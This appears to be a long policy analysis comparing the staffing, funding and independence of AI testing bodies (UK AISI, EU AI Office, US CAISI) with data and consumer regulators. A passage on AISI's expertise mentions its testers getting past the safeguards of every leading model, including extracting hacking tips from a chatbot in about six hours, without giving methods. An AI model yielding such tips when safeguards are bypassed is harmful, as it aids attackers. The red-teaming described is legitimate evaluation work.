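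The DPC replied that critics ignored the complaints it had closed, and in 2022 it published figures showing that it had concluded about two-thirds of the cross-border complaints it led. The campaign group had counted major cases instead, so both figures could be right. The DPC also noted that it had issued about two-thirds of privacy fines in Europe in 2022, although the board had forced it to raise some of them. The Irish Times' *Data Protection Commission sought €10m budget increase to beef up staff numbers* (2025) describes a budget request in which the DPC complained of an "(unfair) narrative of recent years". The DPC compared its entire workforce of 280 with the 270 people the European Commission had working on the Digital Services Act alone.

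### Larger fines, but little money

The DPC has since imposed large fines without the board having to step in. Two commissioners replaced the single commissioner in February 2024, and a third joined in October 2025. Irish Examiner's *Data Protection Commission issued fines of €652m in 2024* reported penalties of €310 million for LinkedIn and €251 million for Meta. In 2025 the DPC fined TikTok €530 million over data transfers to China, after the other authorities had agreed to its draft. In September 2026 it fined Google €403 million over location tracking (Data Protection Commission, 2026).

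The Google case also shows that the DPC remains slow. It opened the inquiry in February 2020 and took more than six and a half years to decide it. The practices in question dated from 2018 to 2020, and Google had changed several of them before the DPC fined it.

By September 2026, Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC) had levied about €4.5 billion in fines but received barely €20 million, less than half of one percent, according to The Irish Times' *Why it may take years for Google to pay* (2026). Irish courts must confirm a fine before it becomes payable, and large companies appeal. Court rulings can also affect the orders that come with a fine. In June 2026 the DPC was reconsidering its ban on TikTok's data transfers after a ruling, according to The Irish Times' *Data Protection Commission reconsidering TikTok data-transfer ban after court ruling* (2026).

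The CFPB's early cases moved faster partly because the banks settled. A bank that deals with several regulators every year has reasons to end a dispute, and a refund to customers is easier to defend in public than a payment to a government. A technology company has less reason to settle if it expects a long appeal and can earn money from the disputed practice during it. AI developers may behave more like the technology companies, at least while delaying a model's release by a few months could cost them more than legal fees.

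### Why the records differ

The CFPB started with more expertise than the DPC. It had higher pay, a larger staff and people from agencies that already examined banks, while the DPC had to learn to investigate global technology firms as it was still hiring. The DPC has improved since, and in 2025 it concluded four large inquiries with fewer than 300 staff. The CFPB has more than three times as many staff and has brought one new case since changing its priorities.

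The CFPB and the DPC have had different problems with independence. The CFPB stood up to the industry when its directors wanted it to, but it could not resist a president who chose a hostile director. No Irish government has tried to shut the DPC down, and EU law would forbid it. The DPC has also acted against the Irish state, including by fining the national health service €645,000 (Data Protection Commission, 2026). The doubts about the DPC are over whether it is too close to the companies it regulates. Privacy campaigners objected when Niamh Sweeney, a former Facebook lobbyist in Ireland, was appointed as its third commissioner.

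EU law does not fully protect such bodies from hostile governments either. In 2011 Hungary replaced its data protection commissioner with a new authority and ended the commissioner's term nearly three years early. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2014 that ending the term early was illegal. By then the original term had only a few months left, and the new authority stayed in place.

Funding explains some of the difference between the two regulators. The CFPB's 2024 budget was more than 20 times the DPC's, which helps explain its early speed, and the DPC decided more large cases as its budget grew. But funding can't explain why the DPC accepted Facebook's legal argument or proposed no fine for Meta. It can't explain the CFPB's collapse either, since the bureau still had $350 million in unspent general funds in April 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service.

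Leadership is the best explanation for the changes at the CFPB. Enforcement fell within weeks of Vought's arrival, under the same statute and with nearly the same staff. The case for leadership is weaker in Ireland. Disputes at the European board became rarer after the change of commissioners in 2024, but by then the board had settled many of the legal questions. Also, Helen Dixon, the previous commissioner, had signed the €1.2 billion decision, although under orders.

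The CFPB and Ireland's DPC were both purpose-built, so their type of origin cannot explain the contrast between them. But the CFPB's founders built an enforcement agency during a financial crisis, while the DPC's built a complaints office. The DPC kept some of that office's preference for settling matters quietly after it gained the power to fine. This fits the imprinting theory, though a small regulator facing very rich opponents might have been just as cautious without that history.

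Critics most often suggest Ireland's reliance on the companies as the explanation. Ten companies, most of them American multinationals, pay more than half of the country's corporation tax, which brings in more than a quarter of all its tax revenue. The Irish government went to court to avoid collecting €13 billion in back taxes from Apple. None of this proves that anyone pressured the DPC, and Luxembourg is a counterexample. It is even smaller than Ireland and hosts Amazon's European headquarters, but its regulator fined Amazon €746 million in 2021, the largest GDPR fine at that time. Still, EU lawmakers did not want to depend on the host country again. In the Digital Services Act of 2022 they gave the European Commission the main responsibility for the largest platforms, and in the AI Act they did the same for general-purpose AI models.

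## Can an office inside government hire people who understand frontier models?

The CFPB could pay for technologists because Congress let it set its own salaries. None of the three main AI bodies had such a law. Each began inside a government department or the European Commission, with pay scales and recruitment rules meant for career officials. Someone who can find a hidden flaw in a frontier model can often earn many times an official's salary at the company that built it. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has nevertheless hired more than 100 technical staff, so it is the best available test of whether a ministry unit can compete for such people.

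### From taskforce to institute

In April 2023 British ministers announced £100 million for a taskforce on frontier AI. The next month Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, met the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind at Downing Street. They told him that the pace of progress had surprised even them, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), a reprint of a New York Times story. In June ministers chose Ian Hogarth, a technology investor, to chair the taskforce. In its first progress report, in September, the taskforce recorded that the department had employed one full-time frontier researcher when Hogarth arrived. That November, at a summit of world leaders at Bletchley Park, Sunak announced that the taskforce would become a permanent institute.

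An early version of the AI Security Institute's website listed "over 30" technical staff. By July 2026 there were more than 100, according to the annual report of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT, 2026). The institute's June 2026 job advert, *Director AISI*, puts its total staff at about 200. The non-technical half work on policy, operations, delivery and national security. Press reports of "roughly 100 employees" probably count only the technical staff.

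The institute's leaders call it a "startup in the government" and recruited its senior staff accordingly. In the spring of 2026 the interim director was Adam Beaumont, formerly chief AI officer at the intelligence agency GCHQ. The chief technology officer, Jade Leung, had led a governance team at OpenAI. Geoffrey Irving, the chief scientist, and Chris Summerfield, the research director, had between them led teams at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford.

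AISI's tests suggest that its staff have real expertise. The staff found serious safety gaps in every leading model they tested, and in 2026 they needed about six hours to get hacking tips out of OpenAI's newest chatbot. Other governments' institutes and independent testers use Inspect, AISI's free software for running evaluations. The number of gaps slightly overstates the staff's skill, because it also reflects how weak the models' safeguards are. The adoption of Inspect is better evidence, since outside specialists could have built or chosen something else.

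AISI's staff still know less than the developers do. Developers do not tell AISI how they train their top models, so its testers have to work out from a model's behaviour what an engineer at the company could look up.

### A way round the hiring rules

British government departments must normally fill civil service jobs through fair and open competition, advertising each post and appointing on merit. The Civil Service Commission enforces this rule. The Commission's *Supporting urgent and specialist recruitment to meet a government priority* (2026) explains that AISI approached it in 2024 because leading AI researchers expect to start work about a week after applying.

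The Constitutional Reform and Governance Act lets the Commission exempt an appointment from open competition if the needs of the civil service justify it. For senior posts, a department ordinarily has to seek approval for each person, but the Commission gave AISI a "class approval". It agreed the types of role and the selection method in advance, and AISI could then hire anyone who met those terms without asking again. In return, AISI had to put candidates through several technical and behavioural interviews and report regularly on its hires. The Commission was satisfied with the results, raised the department's allowance of exempt appointments and has since offered the same arrangement to other organisations.

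The Civil Service Commission's *Exceptions recorded under class/bulk approvals at and above Pay Band 2* (2025) names 33 people hired this way at senior levels from April to September 2025, 15 of them by AISI. Pay Band 2 is the level of a director, who would usually run a large division. Several of the 15 led teams, but four were research or software engineers with no managerial title. The band can refer to a person's salary instead of their rank, so AISI seems to have used it to pay engineers like directors. The other 18 were all on loan from outside employers, mostly law firms and universities.

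AISI also needed to pay more than the standard pay scales allow. Its adverts for research posts have offered packages of up to £145,000, made up of an ordinary base salary of about £69,000 and a "technical talent allowance" of about £76,000, which raises pay without changing the grade.

The AI Security Institute (AISI) pays no more at the top than the rest of government. It advertised the director's job at £100,000 to £162,500, according to a version of the advert on another job site. A month later, the Cabinet Office offered up to £163,000 for someone to promote the use of AI across the civil service (Dunton, 2026, *Cabinet Office offers up to £163k for AI innovation director*). A senior engineer at AISI can therefore earn almost as much as the director, which is common in technology companies but would be odd in most ministries.

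None of this matches what the companies pay. Many AISI researchers gave up multimillion-dollar packages, and some call the job a "tour of duty". The institute also attracts people who could not ordinarily join the civil service. One of its job adverts invited applications from people who do not meet its standard nationality requirements. Xander Davies, who leads the team that attacks models' safeguards, is a 25-year-old American who turned down technology jobs in San Francisco.

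AISI thus used special permission to get much of what the CFPB got through its statute. Permission is quicker to obtain but easier to lose, because a future Commission could narrow the class approvals and a future minister could stop the allowance, both without a vote in Parliament.

### Which department is responsible now

This problem is no longer hypothetical, because AISI moved to the Cabinet Office in July 2026. The government's web page *Department for Science, Innovation and Technology* lists AISI's old department as having existed until 2026 and names the three departments that took over its work. Yet on November 30, a page on AISI's site still described the institute as part of the old department. That page was a letter from AISI's two directors, *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026).

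The Cabinet Office is AISI's parent, and the website is out of date. Liam Byrne, who chairs a Commons committee, wrote to AISI's director in September and copied the letter, *Business and Trade Committee meeting* (2026), to the AI minister at the Cabinet Office and the business department.

The larger allowance of exempt appointments belonged to a department that no longer exists, so the Cabinet Office presumably has to take over that allowance or negotiate its own. Reorganisation may also make hiring somewhat harder. According to the Institute for Government, the old department had trouble recruiting for senior roles when it took over the government's digital services.

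### Staff, money and pay

The European and American bodies have the same type of origin as AISI but far fewer resources. The Commission counted more than 125 staff in the whole EU AI Office in 2025, but most of them work on other parts of the AI Act or on promoting AI in Europe. Stan (2026) reported in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that the unit that evaluates models had 36 people when the Commission's enforcement powers began. In September, the New York Times put the number at about 40, according to issue 112 of the EU AI Act Newsletter.

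The American centre, CAISI, receives $10 million a year, about one-eighth of AISI's budget, according to ABC News. That ratio is consistent with DSIT's plan to spend £240 million on AISI over the four years from April 2026, which is £60 million, or about $80 million, a year. AISI's website gives a slightly higher figure of £66 million a year.

| Body | All staff | Technical staff | Yearly budget | Top pay |
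|---|---|---|---|---|
| AISI (UK) | About 200 (June 2026) | More than 100 (July 2026) | £60–66 million, or $80–88 million (2026), before an extra £120 million announced in October | £145,000 for researchers (May 2026); £162,500 for the director (June 2026) |
| EU AI Office | More than 125 (2025) | 36 in the unit that evaluates models (July 2026); about 40 (September 2026) | Part of the Commission's general budget | Standard EU staff scales |
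| CAISSI (US) | Perhaps 40 at most (estimate from its budget) | Fewer than that | $10 million (2026) | A little under $200,000, the usual federal ceiling (2026) |

The estimate for CAISSI assumes that an expert costs $250,000 a year, including pensions, equipment and office space. Forty experts would use the whole $10 million, leaving nothing for computing, so the true number is probably lower.

The gap between AISI and CAISI may widen. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026) does not state what period the October money covers. If that money covers the same four years as the £240 million, AISI will have an average of £90 million a year, about $120 million.

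In June 2026 the US House science committee unanimously approved a bill that would write the American centre into law, authorise $20 million a year for it from 2027 to 2032, and cap the number of "critical technical experts" it could hire. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) describes two amendments that the bill's sponsor, Jay Obernolte, proposed and then withdrew, one to raise the sum to $100 million and the other to remove the cap. Obernolte called $20 million "insufficient" but conceded that nobody yet knew the right amount. The centre could receive less than $20 million, since Congress decides each year how much of an authorised sum to provide.

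### Enough people for how many models?

Suppose that five companies are at the frontier and that each puts out one major model a quarter, which makes 20 releases a year. Suppose also that a decent evaluation takes ten people six weeks, or 60 person-weeks. The year's releases then need:

20 × 60 = 1,200 person-weeks

At 44 working weeks a year, that is about 27 people working on it full time. AISI could do this work with roughly a quarter of its technical staff. The EU's unit would need three-quarters of its 36 people, who also have to read the companies' safety documents and prepare any legal case. CAISI would need two-thirds of its staff, even on the generous estimate of 40.

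Releases also tend to come close together, because companies do not like to be behind a rival for long. If three of the five companies launched in the same month, 30 testers would be busy at once. The EU unit would have six people left for everything else, while AISI would have at least 70. Budgets differ even more than staff numbers, with about $4 million per release at AISI and $500,000 at CAISI.

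The total depends heavily on the assumptions. A serious test of whether a model can help make a biological weapon may take much longer than six weeks, and if each evaluation needed twice the work, the total would be about 55 people, more than the EU unit or CAISI could provide. But software such as Inspect automates some of the work, and a company's minor update may need only a short check.

As a rough comparison, DSIT reported that AISI had tested more than 30 of the most advanced models by July 2026, less than three years after it was founded. That is around 11 a year, or a little over half of the 20 in the example. But AISI's staff do much besides testing, including research on how to keep AI systems under human control and how chatbots can change people's political opinions.

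*Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) calls AISI's technical staff its most critical asset and warns against overstretching them. It advises the institute not to become a research funder or lead the use of AI in public services. The worry is reasonable even though AISI is the best staffed of the three bodies. More money cannot quickly bring in more people who have worked on frontier models, since most of them are at the companies.

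### Coming and going

All 15 AISI hires on the Commission's list had 24-month approvals. AISI has to accept two-year terms to hire quickly, so it will regularly lose staff. If everyone on a technical staff of 100 were on such a term and left at the end of it, AISI would have to replace 50 people a year. The real figure will be lower, because some staff have permanent jobs and others will get extensions. But the appointments on the 2025 list should start to run out in the spring of 2027, less than a year after the move to the Cabinet Office.

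Some turnover is useful because new hires bring more recent knowledge. A researcher who left a frontier company in 2023 knows little about how it trains models in 2026. But when staff leave, the office may also lose what they knew, including which tests failed, which companies were slow to answer and why a threshold was set where it is.

AISI's leadership has changed quickly too. Beaumont was interim director in May 2026, and the institute advertised the permanent job in June. Henry de Zoete, who had advised Sunak on AI, was director by September and shared the leadership with Nate Burnikell by the end of November. Leung left the full-time job of chief technology officer at the end of September for personal reasons. The Cabinet Office kept Leung as part-time vice-chair, alongside a fellowship at Stanford University.

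People who come from AI companies often have a financial interest in them. Hogarth, an early investor in Anthropic, sold the stake after joining the taskforce. Anthropic was worth about $4 billion at the start of 2023 and by May 2026 was heading for $900 billion, so the sale was, in Hogarth's word, "expensive". Few researchers would face such a stark choice, but many hold shares in a former employer, and a strict rule requiring them to sell would put some off joining.

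Staff also leave government for AI companies, which raises harder questions. Elizabeth Kelly, the first director of the American centre, left in early 2025 and joined Anthropic within months. In September 2026 Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, wrote to the government to ask how Matt Clifford could take a senior role at Anthropic and remain chair of ARIA, a state agency that funds ambitious research. In the letter, published by the UK Parliament, she also asked what would stop commercially valuable information from reaching the company. Clifford did not work at AISI, but a tester who left AISI for an AI company would know the weaknesses of its rivals' models, information at least as valuable.

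Britain has rules about the jobs that officials may take after leaving government. In November 2026 the Civil Service Commission published a review of how these rules apply to senior civil servants, diplomats and political advisers. The rules are a poor fit for engineers on short contracts. A long ban on joining an AI company would protect the secrets of the firms they tested, but it would make a two-year contract much less attractive, since most of them presumably expect to return to the industry.

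### Buying in expertise

An office that cannot hire enough specialists can pay outsiders. In 2025 the Commission invited bids for contracts worth about €9 million to give the AI Office technical help with AI safety, including evaluations of dangerous abilities. That is a lot of outside work for a unit of 36 people. The contracts let the Commission use specialists who would not accept an official's salary or who lack the EU citizenship its own recruits normally need.

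AISI makes more use of grants. Its Alignment Project, which funds research on making AI systems behave as intended, has awarded more than £27 million, some of it from partner organisations, to over 60 teams. These teams add to knowledge of AI safety, but they do not test new models before release.

Britain also has a growing private testing industry, including the firms Apollo Research and Faculty. Cavanaugh and Camilleri suggested that AISI should help define a standard for trustworthy testing firms, which the national accreditation body could then use to certify them. This would add testers without adding civil servants. But private firms may also sell their services to the developers, so a government that relies on them needs enough skilled staff to notice a lenient test.

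### Why three similar offices differ so much

All three bodies are ministry units, so their type of origin can't explain an eightfold difference in budget. Salaries don't explain it either, at least between Britain and the United States. AISI pays researchers up to £145,000, or about $195,000, which is almost exactly the usual limit for American federal employees. CAISI is small mainly because Congress gives it little money. It has also been less stable: its leaders have changed often and other staff have left. OpenAI, one of the companies whose models CAISI tests, has urged policymakers to give it more money and support.

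The European Commission has the strongest legal powers of the three and enough money overall, but it recruited its technology specialists as contract staff on standard EU pay scales, and they had to be citizens of a member state. This excluded British and American researchers, who make up much of the field. AISI had a similar restriction in principle but found a way to relax it.

Origin may still matter in a narrower sense, through the background of an office's first staff. Hogarth and the researchers who joined the taskforce came from outside government, disliked its hiring methods and asked for exemptions from them. The AI Office grew out of a directorate of Commission officials, who were used to the existing procedures. The theory of imprinting would predict this difference. The American centre also began in 2023 with outsiders in important jobs, including Paul Christiano, a former OpenAI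 researcher who led its work on AI safety, but its standing declined after the change of administration in 2025. Outsiders at the start seem to help only while ministers or legislators keep funding what they built.

Germany now has to make the same choices. Its government decided on June 8, 2026 to set up an AI safety and security institute. *Germany Establishes an AI Safety and Security Institute* (Pralle, Frei and colleagues, 2026) discusses pay and flexibility together with the case for making the institute a GmbH, a limited company. A state-owned company can hire people outside the civil service grades from its first day, without the special permissions that AISI had to negotiate, but it would still depend on the federal budget to pay them.

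## How independent are the testing bodies housed in government departments?

A government that hires good testers can still decide who leads them and which of their findings the public sees. No law protects AISI or the American centre, now called CAISI, from such decisions. The EU AI Office works under a law, but its staff answer to commissioners who also want Europe's AI industry to grow. Most of the evidence on how politicians use this control comes from the United States.

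### The American centre, 2023 to 2026

The Biden administration announced the US AI Safety Institute in November 2023 and placed it inside NIST. The Department of Commerce's *National Institute of Standards and Technology* describes NIST as promoting American innovation and industrial competitiveness, so from the start the institute belonged to an agency with a commercial purpose. Congress did not write the institute into law. According to Longterm Wiki, NIST's leaders intended it to be a long-term asset that would outlast President Biden's executive order on AI. It did, after President Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office in January 2025.

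Axios (2025) reported in February that Trump had not yet nominated a NIST director, a post that requires Senate confirmation. The acting director could serve for only 210 days. The AI Safety Institute's director needed no Senate vote, so the administration could replace that person more easily than the head of NIST.

In June 2025 the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, turned the US AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, removing "safety" from its name and changing its priorities. He acted under Trump's direction, according to NIST (2025). By December 2024 the institute had built a consortium of more than 280 organisations, according to EA Crux Project. These allies did not prevent the changes, although Carpenter's theory of reputation suggests that having so many should have given the institute some protection.

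In a March presentation, NIST (2026) listed five focus areas for the renamed centre. Two concerned the spread of AI, in the American economy and abroad, and a third was tracking competition with China. The other two were supporting the secure deployment of American AI and protecting it from adversaries. The centre still tested models, but most of the list was about American success in the market.

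In April 2026 the administration hired Collin Burns as director and removed him four days later. PYMNTS's *US AI Safety Chief Chris Fall Resigns After 3 Months* (2026) cites a report by The Hill that the White House pushed Burns out because of his ties to Anthropic. Earlier that year, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, the administration had designated Anthropic a supply chain risk because the company would not let the Pentagon use its technology for "any lawful purpose".

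Ties to a company whose models the centre tests are a conflict of interest, and a careful government might have rejected Burns for that reason before he started. Removing him in the middle of a dispute with the company suggests that the dispute mattered too.

Chris Fall, an Energy Department official in Trump's first administration, took over the same month. A Commerce Department spokesperson told MeriTalk that Fall brought the "scientific leadership" needed for America to lead the world in evaluating frontier models.

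In June, the Wall Street Journal, citing unnamed sources, reported that administration officials had told the centre to pause its public reports on AI models while the government implemented a new executive order. The order asked companies to give the government voluntary access to frontier models before release. According to Gizmodo, the sources named Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, as one of the officials behind the instruction. They also described a dispute within the administration, because some officials thought the order gave another group work that the centre was already doing. The sources expected the centre to keep testing models internally.

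Chris Fall resigned as director of CAISI on July 20, after three months. The Commerce Department confirmed his resignation to CyberScoop but gave no reason. Bennet (2026), in *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*, cited a department official who said the appointment had always been interim. NIST's director, Arvind Raman, became acting head, and officials expected to name a permanent director within weeks. In November ABC News reported that the post was still vacant and Raman was doing both jobs.

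On September 29, Trump ordered federal agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" (The White House, *Fact Sheet*, 2026). The centre then took its second new name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. The order kept the existing legal definition of artificial intelligence. *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) found that most officials had complied, though several departments still used both terms.

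This order covered the whole executive branch, so it is weak evidence that the White House singled out the centre. The 2025 renaming is stronger evidence because it came with new priorities for this one office. Still, the president's vocabulary has reached the centre's technical work. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) invited comments on a draft guide to measuring how much an AI system improves people's ability to do a task ("uplift").

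The centre still publishes some of its work, although ABC News claimed it had stopped publishing its research. It has published advice on preparing for incidents during the training and testing of models, and NIST is taking comments on the draft guide until February 22, 2027. The halt affects reports on particular models, which matter more to outsiders because they can use a test result to question a company's safety claims but can do little with a testing manual.

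### Interference or promotion

In October The Information reported that the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House. They would report to Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which relayed the story. An unnamed Commerce official said that Lutnick had invited both men to help manage the centre six months earlier, which would have been around the time Burns lost his job. In November two former officials told the Associated Press anonymously that the administration had recently asked the centre's officials to report informally to a White House office.

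Critics fear that the White House will alter or suppress the centre's findings to please the technology industry. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, told the Associated Press that she hoped nonpartisan or bipartisan experts would do this kind of work. The removal of Burns and the missing reports make the critics' fear reasonable, but nobody has produced evidence that an official changed a test result. Officials may also have paused publication for security reasons, since a detailed account of how a model helps hackers might itself help them. The Journal reported that the instruction came amid concern about the misuse of advanced models in cyberattacks and biological weapons.

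Other observers think being closer to the president could give the centre more prominence and perhaps more money. An office deep inside the Commerce Department may find a serious danger but struggle to get the attention of anyone who can act on it. A White House official gave The Information a similar explanation, citing coordination problems with the department.

There is little sign of these gains so far. Kratsios and Cairncross may have helped manage the centre since April, but it has spent most of that time without a permanent director and its budget remains very small. PYMNTS relayed a CNBC report that the White House did not name the centre among the agencies developing Gold Eagle, its new clearinghouse for finding and fixing cyber vulnerabilities. But Reuters reported that the centre has a role in the administration's framework for testing frontier models before deployment, so the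 White House has not sidelined it completely.

The table separates what officials have confirmed from what depends on press reports.

| Event in 2026 | Confirmed or visible to outsiders | Known only from press reports |
|---|---|---|
| Burns leaves, April | Fall replaced him the same month | The White House pushed him out over ties to Anthropic |
| Model reports stop, June | Congress asked in August why they had stopped | Administration officials, including Cairncross, ordered the pause |
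| Fall resigns, July | The Commerce Department confirmed it | The job was always temporary |
| White House takes a larger role, October and November | The White House did not answer specific questions about the centre | Three officials would move, and staff would report informally |

The loss of two directors and the halt in reports are well established. The motives are less certain, and so is the new reporting line, although two news organisations described it separately.

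### AISI and the prime minister

AISI has been a ministerial project from the beginning. Michelle Donelan, then science secretary, introduced the founding paper that the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology published in 2023. Her successor, Peter Kyle, announced the 2025 change of name at the Munich Security Conference, as he told the chair of the Commons science committee in a letter ten days later (Kyle, 2025).

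The AI Now Institute, a research group often critical of the industry, objected to the institute's accompanying partnership with the Ministry of Defence's science laboratory. It saw the change as a turn towards using frontier AI in defence.

Despite this close relationship, AISI's directors, de Zoete and Burnikell, bluntly warned Andy Burnham in a letter dated November 29, 2026 that AI's capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them, though they remained highly uncertain. They also wrote that "current safety techniques have significant limitations", as quoted in The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026), and saw no reliable evidence that those techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems.

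The letter is weaker evidence of independence than it first appears. Burnham asked AISI to publish it, according to *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026). His office released the letter ten minutes after announcing his remarks to the Liaison Committee, a group of senior MPs who question the prime minister. He used it to argue for a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety, which he hopes to agree during Britain's presidency of the G20 group of large economies in 2027. The directors criticised the state of safety research but not the government, and a letter that Burnham did not want published would be a better test of their independence.

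AISI and the American centre both depend on their political leaders' willingness to let them speak. Burnham wanted AISI's warnings in public, while officials in Washington reportedly wanted fewer reports. Neither office had a legal right to publish, so the difference came from the politicians.

AISI has gained a good deal from being close to the prime minister. Burnham read its assessment within a day or so and questioned the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind about the risks that weekend. He announced a new cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair, and promised that AISI would publish details of new international standards before the next G20 meeting. A separate regulator might have waited weeks for a meeting with a junior minister. The Budget provided another £500 million, but that money covers cyber defence and the protection of schools, hospitals and councils as well as frontier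 AI testing.

In return for these gains, AISI loses some control over its agenda. When the prime minister promises standards by a certain date, its staff have to deliver them, even if they think another model needs testing first. Burnham has also offered their expertise to other governments and AI companies, and that work will compete for the same staff's time.

Jade Leung's government roles show how closely AISI's work is tied to the rest of the government's AI policy. Until the end of September 2026 she was both AISI's chief technology officer and the prime minister's AI adviser, and as adviser she supported work on economic growth as well as national security. Narayan, the AI minister, credited her with helping to set up AI Growth Zones, areas where the government encourages data centre construction. The Cabinet Office announced that she is now AISI's vice-chair and advises the government's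 AI Taskforce on security.

This arrangement gave AISI's technical staff an advocate in Downing Street who understood their work. The Star quoted her as worrying most about how slowly governments respond to the technology, which does not suggest she was trying to protect the industry. But she also advised on attracting investment and helped run the tests of companies that might invest. A regulator with conflicting mandates usually has two teams that can disagree. When one person holds both jobs, she weighs the conflict privately, and there is no paperwork on it for a parliamentary committee to request.

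Parliament has already had trouble getting access to the institute. On September 7 Byrne complained that a Commons committee had asked to meet AISI in July and had waited almost two months for a reply. AISI then proposed a date during the party conference recess, when MPs would be unavailable. A new director and the move to the Cabinet Office may explain the delay, but a body legally required to report to Parliament would have found it harder to let the request wait.

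AISI also depends on the companies, despite its closeness to Burnham. In September the Financial Times reported that Anthropic had withheld its latest model from the institute. AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe* reports that Ed Davey, leader of the Liberal Democrats, raised the matter in the House of Commons. The prime minister could answer questions about it and press Anthropic's chief executive, but he had no law to make the company hand over the model. AISI needs companies' permission to test their models, so it has reason to be careful about how it criticises them.

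### The European Commission's two jobs

The European Commission has the same conflict and states it openly. Its decision of January 24, 2024 created the AI Office inside the department for digital policy and made it subject to that department's yearly plan. The office was to help enforce the coming AI Act while also supporting the development and use of trustworthy AI that would add to Europe's competitiveness and economic growth.

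When the office opened that June, one director headed its separate units for regulation, safety, innovation, research and socially useful AI. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for digital policy since December 2024, presented the AI Continent Action Plan in 2025 to build up Europe's AI industry. She also oversees the staff who supervise general-purpose models.

The conflict can favour different companies at different times. If the Commission wants a strong European developer, it has reason to go easy on Mistral, the French company that is Europe's best known. It also has reason to go easy on American developers when European firms depend on their models or when the United States threatens tariffs. The Commission negotiates trade for the whole EU, so the commissioners who would vote on fining an American AI company also have to consider how the fine would affect steel and car exports.

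Competition policy provides an example. In September 2025 the Commission delayed a fine against Google over its advertising technology after the trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, objected, according to Reuters and the news service MLex, which relied on unnamed sources. The Commission imposed the €2.95 billion fine a few days later. Trade pressure therefore affected the timing, but it is unclear whether it changed the outcome. That November, Lutnick publicly linked lower American tariffs on steel and aluminium to changes in the EU's digital rules.

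In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and Mistral, asked for a two-year pause in key parts of the AI Act. A Commission spokesperson ruled out any pause, but four months later the Commission proposed delaying the rules for high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring, by up to 16 months. The delay became law in July 2026, as The National Law Review reported.

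The Commission's official reason for the delay was that the technical standards companies needed were not ready. This was true, but its spokesperson had refused a delay when the standards were already late. The rules for general-purpose models, which matter most for frontier AI, kept their original dates, so companies did not get everything they had pressed for. The Commission's power to enforce these rules began on schedule in August 2026.

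This evidence is mostly about lawmaking, where politicians are supposed to listen to industry. It shows that the Commission responds to concerns about competitiveness, but not that it has spared a particular AI developer. The Commission depends less on any one company's taxes than Ireland does, but unlike Ireland's data protection regulator, it also negotiates tariffs.

### Scoring the three bodies

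Gilardi's index, which averages scores from 0 (least independent) to 1, allows a rough comparison of the three bodies' formal independence. None of them has a governing board, so this comparison leaves out that dimension and averages the other four. The scores for AISI and CAISSI are based on the documents and announcements that created them in 2023, and those for the AI Office are based on the Commission's 2024 decision and the AI Act.

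| Question | AISI | CAISSI | EU AI Office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head: length of term | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Head: who appoints | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Head: grounds for dismissal | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Head: limits on other government posts | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Head: limits on reappointment | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Head: independence a requirement | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **Average for the head** | **0.06** | **0.06** | **0.10** |
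| Independence stated in law | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Duties towards the government | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Duties towards parliament | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Who can overturn its decisions | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **Average for political relationships** | **0.25** | **0.25** | **0.25** |
| Source of budget | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Control of budget | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Control of internal structure | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Control of staffing | 0 | 0 | 0 |
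| **Average for autonomy** | **0** | **0** | **0** |
| **Regulatory powers** | **0** | **0** | **0.25** |

The results are:

AISI and CAISSI = (0.06 + 0.25 + 0 + 0) ÷ 4 ≈ 0.08

EU AI Office = (0.10 + 0.25 + 0 + 0.25) ÷ 4 = 0.15

The AI Office scores higher on appointments because the commissioners choose its head together, while one or two ministers choose the heads of the other two. It gets 0.25 for powers because its staff prepare decisions that the Commission then makes. Without the powers dimension, the scores would be almost the same, at about 0.12 for the AI Office and 0.10 for the other two.

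Several of these scores involve judgement. AISI's leaders had a lot of freedom to design the institute, and it later got special permission to hire outside the usual rules. Giving half a point for each would raise AISI's index to 0.14, but the founding paper guaranteed neither.

### Where the index misleads

Most importantly, the index correctly shows that all three offices have very little legal protection, but it is a poor guide to the differences between them. AISI and CAISSI have the same score, yet in the autumn of 2026 one was advising a prime minister who publicised its warnings, while the other had no permanent director and published no new reports on models. A low score means that politicians can interfere, but whether they do depends on who they are and what they want.

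About four-fifths of the score for AISI and CAISSI comes from a single answer. Neither founding document gave the body a duty to report to its legislature, and the index counts that as full independence from parliament. Fewer duties towards politicians may well give an established regulator outside a ministry more freedom, but an office inside a ministry without this duty is answerable only to ministers. The index therefore counts it as independence that AISI could keep Byrne's committee waiting for almost two months.

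The score for dismissal is also too generous. The index gives 0.33 when the rules contain nothing on how a head may be dismissed, and Burns lasted four days in a post with that score.

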